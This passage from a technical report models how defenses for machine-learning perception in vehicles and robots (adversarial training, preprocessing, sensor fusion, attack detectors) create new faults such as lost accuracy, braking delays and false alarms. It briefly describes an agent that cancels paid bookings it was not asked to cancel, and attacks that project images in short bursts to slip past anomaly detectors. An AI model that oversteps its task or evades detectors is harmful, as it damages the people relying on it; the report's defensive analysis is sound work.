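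| Query limit | Zero for every method that exceeds the limit | 0.0000279 |
| Adversarial training and query limit | Both changes | 0.0000131 |

Adversarial training is a new configuration here, as it should be. The table also shows how it affected different attacks. All the query-based methods exceed the limit, so the value that remains with a limit comes from other attacks. Subtracting it from the total gives the contribution of the query-based ones:

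| Model | Query-based attacks | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00102 | 0.0000279 |
| After adversarial training | 0.00157 | 0.0000131 |

Adversarial training raised the risk from query-based attacks by about half and roughly halved the risk from other attacks. Total risk rose because query-based attacks made up 97% of the original total. Adversarial training works well with a query limit because the limit removes the attacks that adversarial training made worse.

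This result depends partly on the weights given to each type of attacker. Where all three types were possible, query-based attackers had a weight of 0.6, those with a substitute model 0.3 and those who know the model 0.1. Because the weights are fixed, the calculation doesn't let attackers switch to queries when their substitute model no longer works. If they could switch, adversarial training alone would look even worse.

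Yamaguchi derived the limit from the attacker's minimum of 50 queries, without considering how many queries honest customers make. A shop that needs to classify 60 items could exceed the limit. This tree omits both blocked customers and lost clean accuracy. In an attack-fault-defense tree, they would be fault leaves under a second top event, such as "a legitimate customer gets a wrong result or none".

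A query limit would help less in the braking example, because an attacker can buy the same model of car and test patterns on it at home.

### Preprocessing changes the image and takes time

Blurring or compressing an image can change the classifier's answer, so preprocessing, like adversarial training, changes A2, A4 and F1 and needs its own column of values. With both defenses available, there are four configurations, and each must be measured separately. The effects can't simply be added up, because how well a model does on blurred images may depend on whether it was trained on them.

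Unlike adversarial training, preprocessing is a separate step that takes time and can fail. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 1.4 meters in a tenth of a second. The tree therefore gets a new fault branch, S AND F5, where S means that preprocessing is on and F5 means that the delay makes the vehicle brake too late. If the preprocessing software crashes and no image reaches the classifier, the effect is the same as that of F2. The crash also needs a leaf that counts only when preprocessing is on.

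An attacker can defeat preprocessing by designing a pattern that survives it, which raises the value of A2 in that column. The position of the preprocessing step in the vehicle also matters, because if the attacker inserts images after it, A4 keeps the value it has without preprocessing.

### Fusion and ensembles change the gates

Suppose the vehicle also has a radar, and each sensor decides independently whether there is an obstacle. R1 means that the radar misses a real obstacle and R2 that it reports one on a clear road. The effect depends on how the controller combines the two reports. For ordinary errors by the classifier and the radar alone, the minimal cut sets are:

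| Configuration | Failure to brake | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | {F1} | {G1} |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | {F1, R1} | {G1}, {R2} |
| Brake only if both do | {F1}, {R1} | {G1, R2} |

Each rule protects against one top event and creates a new single point of failure for the other. "Sensor fusion" therefore can't be one defense node, because the analyst has to know the rule before drawing the gates.

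If either report is enough, the cut sets for the two attacks on the classifier gain R1 and become {A1, A2, R1} and {A3, A4, R1}. Likewise, a camera failure causes harm only if R1 also occurs. A5 and F3 remain single points of failure because both sensors rely on the same controller and brakes.

All this applies to late fusion, where each sensor's data gets its own interpretation before the system combines the results. In early fusion, one model receives the combined data from both sensors. The radar then has no separate output that could go into an AND gate, and an attack on one sensor may be enough to fool the whole model. The tree should therefore treat early fusion like adversarial training, as a replacement model with new leaf values. *SoK* lists both types of fusion among the stages that attackers can target, so a tree with fusion also needs leaves for attacks on the radar and on the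 fusion itself.

An ensemble changes a smaller part of the tree. If three classifiers vote on each camera image, A2, A4 and F1 each become a 2-out-of-3 gate with one leaf per classifier. A1, A3 and F2 stay as they are, because all three classifiers use the same camera, and a camera failure alone still causes a failure to brake. The leaves under each gate aren't independent, since a pattern that fools one classifier often fools the others, so the tree needs another leaf for patterns that fool several classifiers at once.

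### Side effects in other published trees

Three recent models of systems with machine learning attach defenses to trees in detail, but none has a branch in which a defense causes the harm.

Mollah and colleagues include 12 defenses for connected vehicles, among them input sanitization and redundant inference, which resemble preprocessing and ensembles. They give each attack leaf a vulnerability between 0 and 1, based on the number of defenses and the quality of intrusion detection. A leaf with one defense and no intrusion detection has a vulnerability of 0.5, and a leaf with any five defenses and the best intrusion detection has a vulnerability of 0. Adding a defense can never raise a leaf's vulnerability, so a redundant model that made a car brake needlessly would still count as an improvement.

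*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) analyzes a medical assistant based on a large language model. Its defenses change leaf values, which measure how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness. For example, multi-factor authentication lowers the value for hijacking a user's account from 2.84 to 1.23. Anomaly alerts don't change any values, because they don't make a single successful attack any harder. This is consistent with what the values measure, but it means an analyst can't use them to compare a detector with other defenses.

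The model represents side effects only through each defense's cost level, which runs from 1 to 4 and covers engineering work, operations, and inconvenience to users. Requiring human approval for high-impact actions is at level 4. Such approval could also delay urgent medical advice. One of the three trees covers loss of timely access to records and decision support, but it contains only attacks, so a delay caused by the defense doesn't appear in it.

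Van hamme and colleagues come closest to modeling the side effects of defenses, because their trees include accidental failures. In one scenario, a developer asks the OpenClaw agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves out the condition "unpaid" and cancels paid bookings as well. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the risk from 6 to 3. It also prevents the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, but the tree has no leaf for this failure.

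Other work focuses on the attacks. *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) assigns a risk to each node in trees of attacks on machine-learning systems. *ATAG* (2025) generates graphs of multi-step attacks on applications made up of several AI agents. Jaal and Bahsi describe two studies from 2022 that used attack trees, one for an intrusion detection system and one for an energy grid. The energy-grid study also used a safety-engineering method that starts from the ways a product can fail.

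*Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for queries that fix some leaves and return the minimal cut sets. To find a defense's side effects, an analyst can set all attack steps to "off" and run the same query with and without the defense. For the detector in the braking example, {F4} appears only when the detector is on. For adversarial training, the query returns {F1}, {F2} and {F3} both times, because retraining changes how likely F1 is but not which failures cause harm. An analyst can see that side effect only when the leaves have numbers.

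## Adversarial training and preprocessing: lost accuracy as a fault branch

Adversarial training's side effects mainly change the values of two leaves, F1 (an obstacle missed in an ordinary image) and G1 (an obstacle reported on a clear road). Published tests usually report only clean accuracy, which combines errors that keep a vehicle from braking with errors that don't affect it, so the analyst has to separate them.

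### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to minimize its average loss on the training images. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's output f(x) for an image x gets further from the correct label y. Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss on the worst altered version of each image. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, write this as a min-max objective:

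min over θ of (1/n) × Σᵢ max L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)), where x̃ᵢ can be any image less than ε away from xᵢ

The maximum represents the attacker, and the minimum represents the training. The attack budget, ε, usually limits how much the attacker can brighten or darken each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

Suppose an ordinary image has a loss of 0.1, but some version of it within the budget has a loss of 2.3. Ordinary training uses the loss of 0.1, which is already low, while adversarial training uses 2.3 and changes the parameters to reduce it, even if this makes other ordinary images harder to classify.

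Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so engineers approximate it with the same pixel-by-pixel calculation that attackers use. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. Taking several smaller steps gives a stronger attack but slows training.

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that the model has to give the same answer for every permitted change to every training image. This makes the boundaries between its classes more complicated, and such boundaries fit new images less well. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, recovered some of the lost clean accuracy by altering certain images less during training, with hardly any effect on robustness. The model classified these images correctly, but an attacker could make it misclassify them with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget.

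Another explanation is that models rely on patterns that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues that robust training makes a model give up these patterns and the accuracy they provided.

### From lost accuracy to fault leaves

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cars, trucks and pedestrians, and its test set has 5,000 images with an obstacle and 5,000 of a clear road. Retraining lowers its clean accuracy from 98% to 95%. Sorting the errors by what the vehicle would do gives the following counts:

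| Error | Original model | Retrained model | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses one kind of obstacle with another | 100 | 220 | None |
| Misses an obstacle | 60 | 160 | F1 |
| Reports an obstacle on a clear road | 40 | 120 | G1 |

The vehicle brakes for both cars and trucks, so 120 of the 300 extra errors do not affect its braking. F1 rises from 60/5,000 = 1.2% to 3.2%, and G1 from 0.8% to 2.4%. The three-point loss of accuracy is not enough to calculate either value.

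The next step is to split the errors by operating condition. Suppose 4,000 of the obstacle images were taken in daylight and 1,000 at night, and the retrained model misses 40 of the daylight obstacles (1%) and 120 of the night ones (12%). A vehicle that encounters 5% of its obstacles at night then has an F1 of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12% = 1.55%, while one that encounters half of them at night has an F1 of 6.5%. In the tree, F1 becomes an OR gate over two branches, "daylight AND missed by day" and "night AND missed at night".

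These values still describe single images. A vehicle takes many images of an obstacle as it approaches, so it also matters whether the errors persist from one image to the next.

### A robot that misreads gestures

Lechner and colleagues studied a robot that follows a person from about one meter away. An image classifier recognizes gestures that switch this following mode on or off. A second network controls the robot's movements using readings from a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams.

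They trained the gesture classifier on 1,825 images with three attack budgets, and then tested the robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator wearing a surgical mask:

| Attack budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on training images under attack | Wrong mode changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.4% | Not applicable | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

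Lechner and colleagues left out misread gestures that had no effect, such as an "on" gesture detected when the robot was already on. The last column therefore counts only errors that reach a top event, and these counts don't closely follow clean accuracy. Raising the budget from 0 to 1 more than quadrupled the error rate on ordinary images, from 1.6% to 7.2%, but left the number of wrong mode changes at two. Raising it from 1 to 2 roughly quadrupled the error rate again and multiplied the wrong mode changes by nine. With counts as low as two, some of this difference could be chance.

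The model with a budget of 2 was also a poor defense. It recognized only 32.5% of the attacked training images, about the same as guessing among three classes. One possible reason is that the team retrained only the last few layers of the network.

For the movement network, the team used a stricter method. They defined sets of lidar readings, called safety domains, for which the network must never command the robot to move forward. They then trained the network to minimize the ordinary loss plus a weighted upper bound on the worst loss within these sets. The bound covers every reading in a set, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the team tried.

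| Safety level | When the network must not order the robot forward | Clean accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighboring beams measure at most 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One beam measures at most 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | As level 2, with a wider range for the other beams | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network passed every scenario, but an attacker could make it command the robot to move forward when a large object was 10 cm ahead. At level 1, that attack no longer worked, but the robot failed to get around boxes or through a narrow hallway. At level 2, it also failed to get through a gate.

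This requires two top events, "the robot drives into an object" and "the robot fails to follow its operator". The safety rule makes the collision less likely under attack and the failure to follow more likely in ordinary use. The scenario results can't fill in both trees, because a pass meant the robot maneuvered correctly throughout, while a fail could mean that it collided with something or got stuck.

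### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

Lechner and colleagues define three types of error, using a threshold η above which a loss counts as an error. Each needs a different form in the tree:

| Type | Definition | Form in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The loss is above η for one input and below η for all others close to it | One leaf per image, under an AND or k-out-of-n gate if harm takes several wrong images |
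| Systematic | The loss is above η for every input | One leaf shared by all images, either true or false in a given configuration |
| Conditional | The average loss is above η for one set of inputs and below η for the rest | An AND gate over the condition and the error under that condition |

Mathematically, transient and systematic errors are extreme cases of conditional errors, where the set of affected inputs contains a single input or all of them. A controller that always steers slightly to the left makes a systematic error, and averaging its output over several images won't correct it.

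Choosing the wrong type can change a result by a factor of 10,000. Suppose a vehicle brakes when three images in a row show an obstacle, and the classifier reports a phantom in 0.5% of ordinary images. If these errors are transient and independent, the probability of a phantom in any three consecutive images is 0.005³, or 1 in 8 million. Now suppose all the errors come from bridge shadows, which are present 1% of the time and cause a phantom in half of the images they appear in. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but if a shadow stays in view for all three images, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5³, or 1 in 800.

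Lechner and colleagues classify the gesture errors as transient because they occurred in all seven scenarios. The counts of one to five per scenario fit that classification, but 18 errors are too few to rule out a condition that makes them more common. The evidence for conditional errors in the lidar network is stronger. In every scenario where the robot failed at level 1, it also failed at the higher levels, and the failures at levels 1 and 2 occurred only while it was moving forward, which is close to the situations the rule covers.

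They also prove, under several assumptions, that the expected loss is at least as high outside the safety domains as inside them. The proof compares the same network's loss in these two regions and doesn't compare that network with an ordinary one, so only the experiments show that the training made the robot worse.

### Larger models narrowed the gap

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models to see whether newer techniques had solved the problem. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the model's parameters as well as its inputs during training.

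One task was to steer a simulated car using camera images. Each model was trained on summer and winter images, then drove 100 runs in each of four settings: summer, winter, fall and night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Most ordinary models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. No model adversarially trained with a large attack budget could drive safely even in summer and winter, and no adversarially trained model could handle fall and night. These are conditional errors, and a test set of summer and winter images would have missed many of them.

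The gesture task gave better results. The team collected 459 new test images and measured robust accuracy on a separate validation set, using an attack budget of 8:

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million parameters) | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, with weight perturbation | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| Small transformer (22 million) | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
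| Large transformer (304 million) | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer | Adversarial, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The robust large transformer was about five points less accurate than the best ordinary model. It was slightly more accurate than its ordinary version, but that difference is within the spread between training runs. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the improvements from the new techniques by an order of magnitude. This fits the driving task but is too pessimistic for the transformer, which gained 69 points of robust accuracy. The lidar results fell between these two. Wider networks added a few points, but none with a safety guarantee reached the 80% clean accuracy the team considers necessary on the real robot.

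### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public ranking of models by robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its adversarially trained models with undefended ones. The most robust model on each of three image collections still had a clear deficit:

| Image collection | Attack budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best undefended model |
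|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The best undefended model often has a different architecture, so these gaps overstate the effect of adversarial training. Compared with undefended models of the same or similar architecture, robust models lost an average of 7.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A tree similarly needs to compare the robust model with the one the vehicle would otherwise use.

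The gap in clean accuracy between robust and undefended models is shrinking. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, and those from 2024, the latest year in the ranking, averaged 77.4%, while the best undefended model improved by only 3.5 points.

In *AdROD*, a paper on driving, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an object detector to withstand adversarial patches on stop signs. The share of objects it found in ordinary photos fell from 51.5% to 50.3%, and the share of its detections that were correct fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. After the training, one type of patch hid stop signs or spoiled their detection in 19% of images, down from 73%. But the success rate of patches on people fell only from 69% to 68%. The training reduced accuracy across all kinds of objects, but its benefit depends on what the attacker targets. The tree should therefore split A2, the leaf for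 a pattern that fools the classifier, by type of attack, and lower the values only for attacks that the training made less effective.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an alternative to adversarial training called RobustDet, a detector that uses different weights for attacked and ordinary images. It outperformed two adversarially trained detectors on both kinds of image, but its precision score was still at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on ordinary ones.

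In robotics, the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that recognize a place by matching a camera image to stored ones. Three rounds of plain adversarial training lowered their clean accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points. A new method kept the loss below five points and reached robust accuracies of 47.3% and 55.3%. Plain training eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3%, but lost roughly three times as much clean accuracy as the new method.

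### Is the loss unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* constructs a classification task in which the data itself forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Any classifier that gets at least 99% of ordinary inputs right gets at most 19% right under attack. More training data wouldn't help, because even the best possible classifier for ordinary inputs is vulnerable to attack. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves for another artificial task that the trade-off persists with unlimited data.

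Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real images aren't like this. They measured the distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212. The usual attack budget on the same scale is 0.031, which is too small to move a training image even halfway to one with a different label.

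From this they prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can change an image by less than r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class, which stays the same after any change smaller than r. They attribute the trade-off to current training methods, which generalize poorly to new images.

The argument is convincing for small changes spread across an image, but the proof doesn't show how to find such a classifier. It uses distances to all possible images of a class, and nobody has all those images. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) reaches a similar result for two classes. If the classifier can take any shape, adversarial training shifts the boundary between the classes by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times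 ε if the boundary is smooth. With finite data, the number of samples needed for their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and an image has thousands of dimensions.

Stickers are different because they can completely replace part of an image. If a sticker covers the digits on a speed-limit sign, no training method can recover them from that image.

For someone building a tree today, the dispute matters less than it seems, because a leaf's error rate is that of the model that will run in the vehicle, whether or not a better model is possible in principle.

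### What preprocessing does to ordinary images

Wu and colleagues also tested four kinds of preprocessing with the same detector. The table shows their results for ordinary photos, with processing time as a multiple of the time the detector needs on its own:

| Preprocessing | Objects found | Reports that were correct | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 66.6% | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 49.2% | 65.6% | 6.7 |
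| Smoothing of areas with sharp contrasts | 43.6% | 61.3% | 1.1 |
| Finding suspected patches and filling them in | 51.3% | 66.7% | 5.6 |
| Masking one part of the image after another | 52.0% | 66.2% | 96.6 |

A lower share of objects found means a higher F1, and a lower share of correct reports suggests a higher G1. The photos show everyday scenes, so an analyst would have to repeat the count with road images before using the values. Smoothing is fast but causes many more misses. JPEG compression lowers accuracy slightly, takes a lot of time, and gave almost no protection against patches.

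Masking can reduce accuracy more when an object's identity depends on a small detail. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with one or two masks at a time and compares the model's predictions. If all the predictions for an unattacked image are correct, no patch that fits behind one mask can change the result. On German traffic signs, PatchCleanser lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 99.2% to 96.1% and its accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 74.6%.

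The cause is an error whose rate depends on where the mask falls. In a smaller network, a single mask near the edge of the image raised the error rate by about 3 percentage points, but one over the center raised it to between 50% and 59%. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when their digits are hidden.

Training the ResNet-50 on masked images raised its accuracy under attack to 85.7%, but its clean accuracy with the defense fell further, to 93.7%. The combination of masking and this training therefore needs its own column of leaf values. Saxena and colleagues designed the patches against the undefended model, so an attacker who knows about the masks could succeed more often.

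Another method, diffusion purification, adds random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's pattern, then uses a generative model to remove the noise. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, explain that this can harm ordinary images, because with too much noise the restored image may belong to a different class. A pedestrian could end up looking like something else, which belongs under F1. Their version reached 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet, which they call a record, but the leading model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 62.1% with the same attack budget.

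### Delay as a late-braking fault

An analyst can calculate F5, the leaf for braking too late because of preprocessing, from the vehicle's stopping distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here, v is the speed, t the time before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with t = 0.3 s and a = 7 m/s², the stopping distance is 4.2 + 13.8 = 18 m. Preprocessing that takes an extra time Δt adds v × Δt to this distance.

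F5 is the share of obstacles that first become visible within this added distance. If an obstacle first becomes visible at less than 18 m, the vehicle hits it with or without preprocessing, so that case belongs under a different leaf.

Wu and colleagues' detector processes 66.9 images per second on a computer designed for vehicles and robots, or one every 15 ms. At that speed, the methods in their table would add the following distances at 50 km/h:

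| Preprocessing | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 1.5 ms | 2 cm |
| Finding and filling in patches | 69 ms | 1.0 m |
| JPEG compression | 85 ms | 1.2 m |
| Masking | 1.4 s | 20 m |

If an obstacle appears 18.5 m ahead, a vehicle without preprocessing stops half a meter short of it. With JPEG compression, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 11 km/h. With masking, it hasn't started to brake when it reaches the obstacle, so it hits at 50 km/h. Longer preprocessing delays make collisions more likely and more severe, so an analyst may want separate leaves for minor and serious collisions.

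Diffusion purification is too slow for this purpose. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the time per image from 47 seconds, for the slowest earlier method they tested, to 1.08 seconds. A car at 50 km/h still travels 15 m in that time, and they measured it on a data-center chip that a car wouldn't have. Other kinds of preprocessing can be much faster. *DRIFT* (2025) reports 0.4 ms per image for a small learned filter, compared with 5.5 to 17 seconds for a diffusion method.

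Patch masking is also getting faster. With the 36 masks that Saxena and colleagues used, PatchCleanser runs the model 36 times if all the single-mask predictions agree and up to 666 times if they don't, so it is slowest on images that are hard to classify. *CertMask* (2025) needs only one round of masking and loses little clean accuracy. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested a related method that detects patches, and cut its running time from 155 to 20 ms by using fewer, larger masks. This lowers the value of F5, but false alarms rose by about 5%, which raises the value of another fault leaf.

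The effect of a delay also depends on how the vehicle decides to brake. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a car stopped for a sign only after detecting it in three images, two of them consecutive. If such a car processes its images one at a time, the total delay can be up to three times the delay for one image.

They also slowed the rate at which the car analyzed images while it approached a stop sign with an adversarial patch. One of their defenses switches on only after a sign the car was tracking disappears. At 20 to 30 km/h, it caused almost no late or missed stops, even at the slowest rates. At 40 km/h, late and missed stops became more common when the car analyzed only 5 to 10 images per second. The late-braking branch therefore needs separate values for different speeds, because a single value for F5 would hide this difference.

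## Attack detectors: false alarms as a fault branch

An attack detector does not change the classifier's answers, so it avoids the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training or blurring. Its side effect is false alarms, and the harm they cause depends on how often they occur and how the vehicle responds.

### What a detector adds to the tree

In the tree, a detector adds a block on the attack, a leaf for the attacks it misses and a fault branch for its false alarms. The inhibition gate on the physical attack, (A1 AND A2) AND NOT (D AND NOT M1), covers the block and the missed attacks. The existing leaf F4 covers false alarms if the vehicle discards suspicious images, but a vehicle that brakes at every alarm needs a new leaf, G2, under needless braking.

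People can also interfere with a detector. An attacker can set it off on purpose, and an operator who is tired of false alarms can switch it off. This gives three new leaves for a vehicle that brakes when the detector raises an alarm:

| Leaf | Type | Event |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | Fault | The detector raises an alarm on a clear road with no attack |
| A6 | Attack | The attacker makes the detector raise an alarm on a clear road |
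| N | Fault | Someone has switched the detector off or ignores its alarms |

Physical attack = (A1 AND A2) AND NOT (D AND NOT M1 AND NOT N)

Needless braking caused by the detector = D AND NOT N AND (G2 OR A6)

With the detector on, the physical attack has the minimal cut sets {A1, A2, M1} and {A1, A2, N}. Needless braking gains the minimal cut sets {G2} and {A6}, under the slightly pessimistic assumption that N has no protective effect. A tree with only the original inhibition gate contains {A1, A2, M1} and omits the other three.

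### From a rate per image to alarms per hour

Researchers usually report a false alarm rate per image, but G2 needs a value per hour or per trip. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise 108 false alarms an hour, or almost two a minute, and a vehicle that braked at each one would be unusable.

The usual remedy is to respond only after several flagged images in a row. If false alarms were independent from image to image, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion. The vehicle would then respond to about 0.0001 false alarms an hour, or one in roughly 9,000 hours of driving.

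But false alarms, like the phantom obstacles caused by bridge shadows, tend to persist from one image to the next. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) models this by making the probability of a false alarm depend on whether the previous reading caused an alert.

Suppose the detector still flags 0.1% of ordinary images, but each flagged image has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Flagged images then come in runs with an average length of ten, and 0.9² = 81% of the runs last for at least three images:

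| False alarms per hour | Independent images | 90% chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images | 108 | 108 |
| Separate runs | 108 | 10.8 |
| Runs of three or more images | 0.0001 | 8.7 |

The vehicle brakes needlessly about every seven minutes. The false alarm rate per image is the same in both columns, so G2 can't be calculated from that rate alone.

*LSRE* (2025) presents a monitor for dangerous traffic situations and tests it with and without such filtering on 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving. The monitor wrongly flagged 8.29% of images on its own and 0.98% with a filter that smooths its output over time. If errors were independent between images, waiting for three flagged images in a row would have cut the rate to 0.06%. The filter uses a different rule, so the comparison is rough, but the higher measured rate is what one would expect if false alarms come in runs.

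It is better to count runs of consecutive alarms from the start. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats each run as one event, and calls the event false if no hazard occurs during it or in the next three seconds. It compares monitors at 0.5, 1 and 2 false events per minute, or 30 to 120 an hour. The paper notes that its 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure a rate of one an hour. A monitor with exactly that rate would have a 43% chance of producing no false events during the test.

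Filtering also has drawbacks. Waiting for two more images takes 67 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.9 m. The filter also helps attackers whose attacks need to work only briefly. *SoK* describes an attack that projects an image in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors. M1 therefore has to come from a test with the filter on.

### Rare attacks make most alarms false

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on the attack share, s, as well as on the share of attacks that the detector catches, c, and its false alarm rate, f:

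P(attack, given an alarm) = s × c / (s × c + (1 − s) × f)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacked images and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If one image in a million is attacked, a billion images include 1,000 attacked ones. The detector catches 950 of these but also flags about 1,000,000 ordinary images, so only about 0.1% of its alarms are genuine.

| Attack share | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|
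| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The detector is the same in every row. It looks almost infallible on a test set in which half the images are attacked, but that result is little guide to how reliable its alarms would be on a real road. Even if the detector caught every attack, the last row would barely change. For half of the alarms to be genuine at that attack share, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

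The problem appears even when the share of unsafe cases is much higher. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning. Of 100 cases, 9 were unsafe. Each monitor in one group flagged 5 or 6 of these, but also raised 28 to 44 false alarms on the 91 safe cases. Even with the best combination of these figures, 6 correct alarms and 28 false ones, only 18% of alarms would be correct.

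A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having if the response is mild. Slowing down gently 1,000 times to prevent one serious collision may be acceptable, but 1,000 emergency stops probably wouldn't be.

### One threshold sets two leaves

A typical detector gives each image a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold, τ. The same threshold determines both error rates:

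- Missed-attack rate = P(score < τ, given an attack)
- False alarm rate = P(score ≥ τ, given no attack)

Raising the threshold moves probability from the false-alarm branch to the missed-attack leaf, and lowering it does the opposite. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured this for a monitor that warns when a lidar-based system has missed a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. It looks for ordinary errors rather than attacks, but its threshold works in the same way:

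| Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 5% | 75.9% |

Each row is one setting of the same monitor. If an analyst combined the 5% of missed errors in the bottom row with the 23.9% false alarm rate in the top row, the tree would describe a setting the monitor doesn't have. This can easily happen if a security team fills in M1 and a safety team fills in G2, each using the setting that suits its own branch. To prevent it, analysts should model every threshold as a separate configuration with its own pair of values.

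Comparing two detectors also requires both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Yatbaz and colleagues tested two versions of their monitor, one using a single lidar scan and the other using four in a row. With the alarm threshold at 0.5 for both, the four-scan version caught fewer errors (66% instead of 74%) but had a lower false alarm rate (37% instead of 47%), so these figures don't show which is better. When both versions caught 95% of errors, the four-scan version was better because its false alarm rate was 76%, compared with 82% for the single-scan version.

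### Missed attacks in recent tests

A detector's missed-attack rate depends heavily on the attack. *AD²* (2026) tests detectors for attacks on the camera images of self-driving systems. All of them were good at detecting an attack that blurs the image. On two subtler attacks, existing detectors were less accurate and raised more false alarms, while the paper's own detector remained almost perfect and took 0.16 ms per image, which is fast enough for a car. The detectors learned from labeled examples of attacks, so these results give little evidence of how they would perform against an adaptive attack.

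Optimized attacks can be much harder to detect. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) tests drones that receive faked satellite-navigation signals. Simpler attacks reduced the share of successful missions to between 45% and 67%. Optimized attacks reduced it to 28–29%, yet two of the detectors had alarm rates of only about 10–15%. For these attacks, the missed-attack leaf would need a value of roughly 85–90%. An analyst who measured that value with the simpler attacks would underestimate how often the detectors miss the most damaging ones.

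### What happens after an alarm

A false alarm causes harm only through the response to it, and usually only if something else goes wrong as well. In the tree, each response is an AND gate over the false alarm and a further condition:

| Response | Harm after a false alarm | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | A vehicle behind hits the car | It is following too closely |
| Stop in the lane | Another vehicle hits the stationary car | Its driver notices too late |
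| Hand over to a person | The car does the wrong thing or nothing | The person isn't ready |
| Discard the image | The car fails to brake | There is an obstacle ahead and the false alarm persists |
| Stop using the camera | The car fails to brake | The radar misses an obstacle |

When a false alarm makes a car brake, the duration of the braking matters a great deal. If both drivers brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by the front car's loss of speed multiplied by the reaction time of the driver behind. Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, 14 m apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car stops completely, the driver behind would need a gap of 21 m to avoid it, so the cars collide. If the front car slows by only 8 km/h before the alarm ends, the gap shrinks by 3.3 m.

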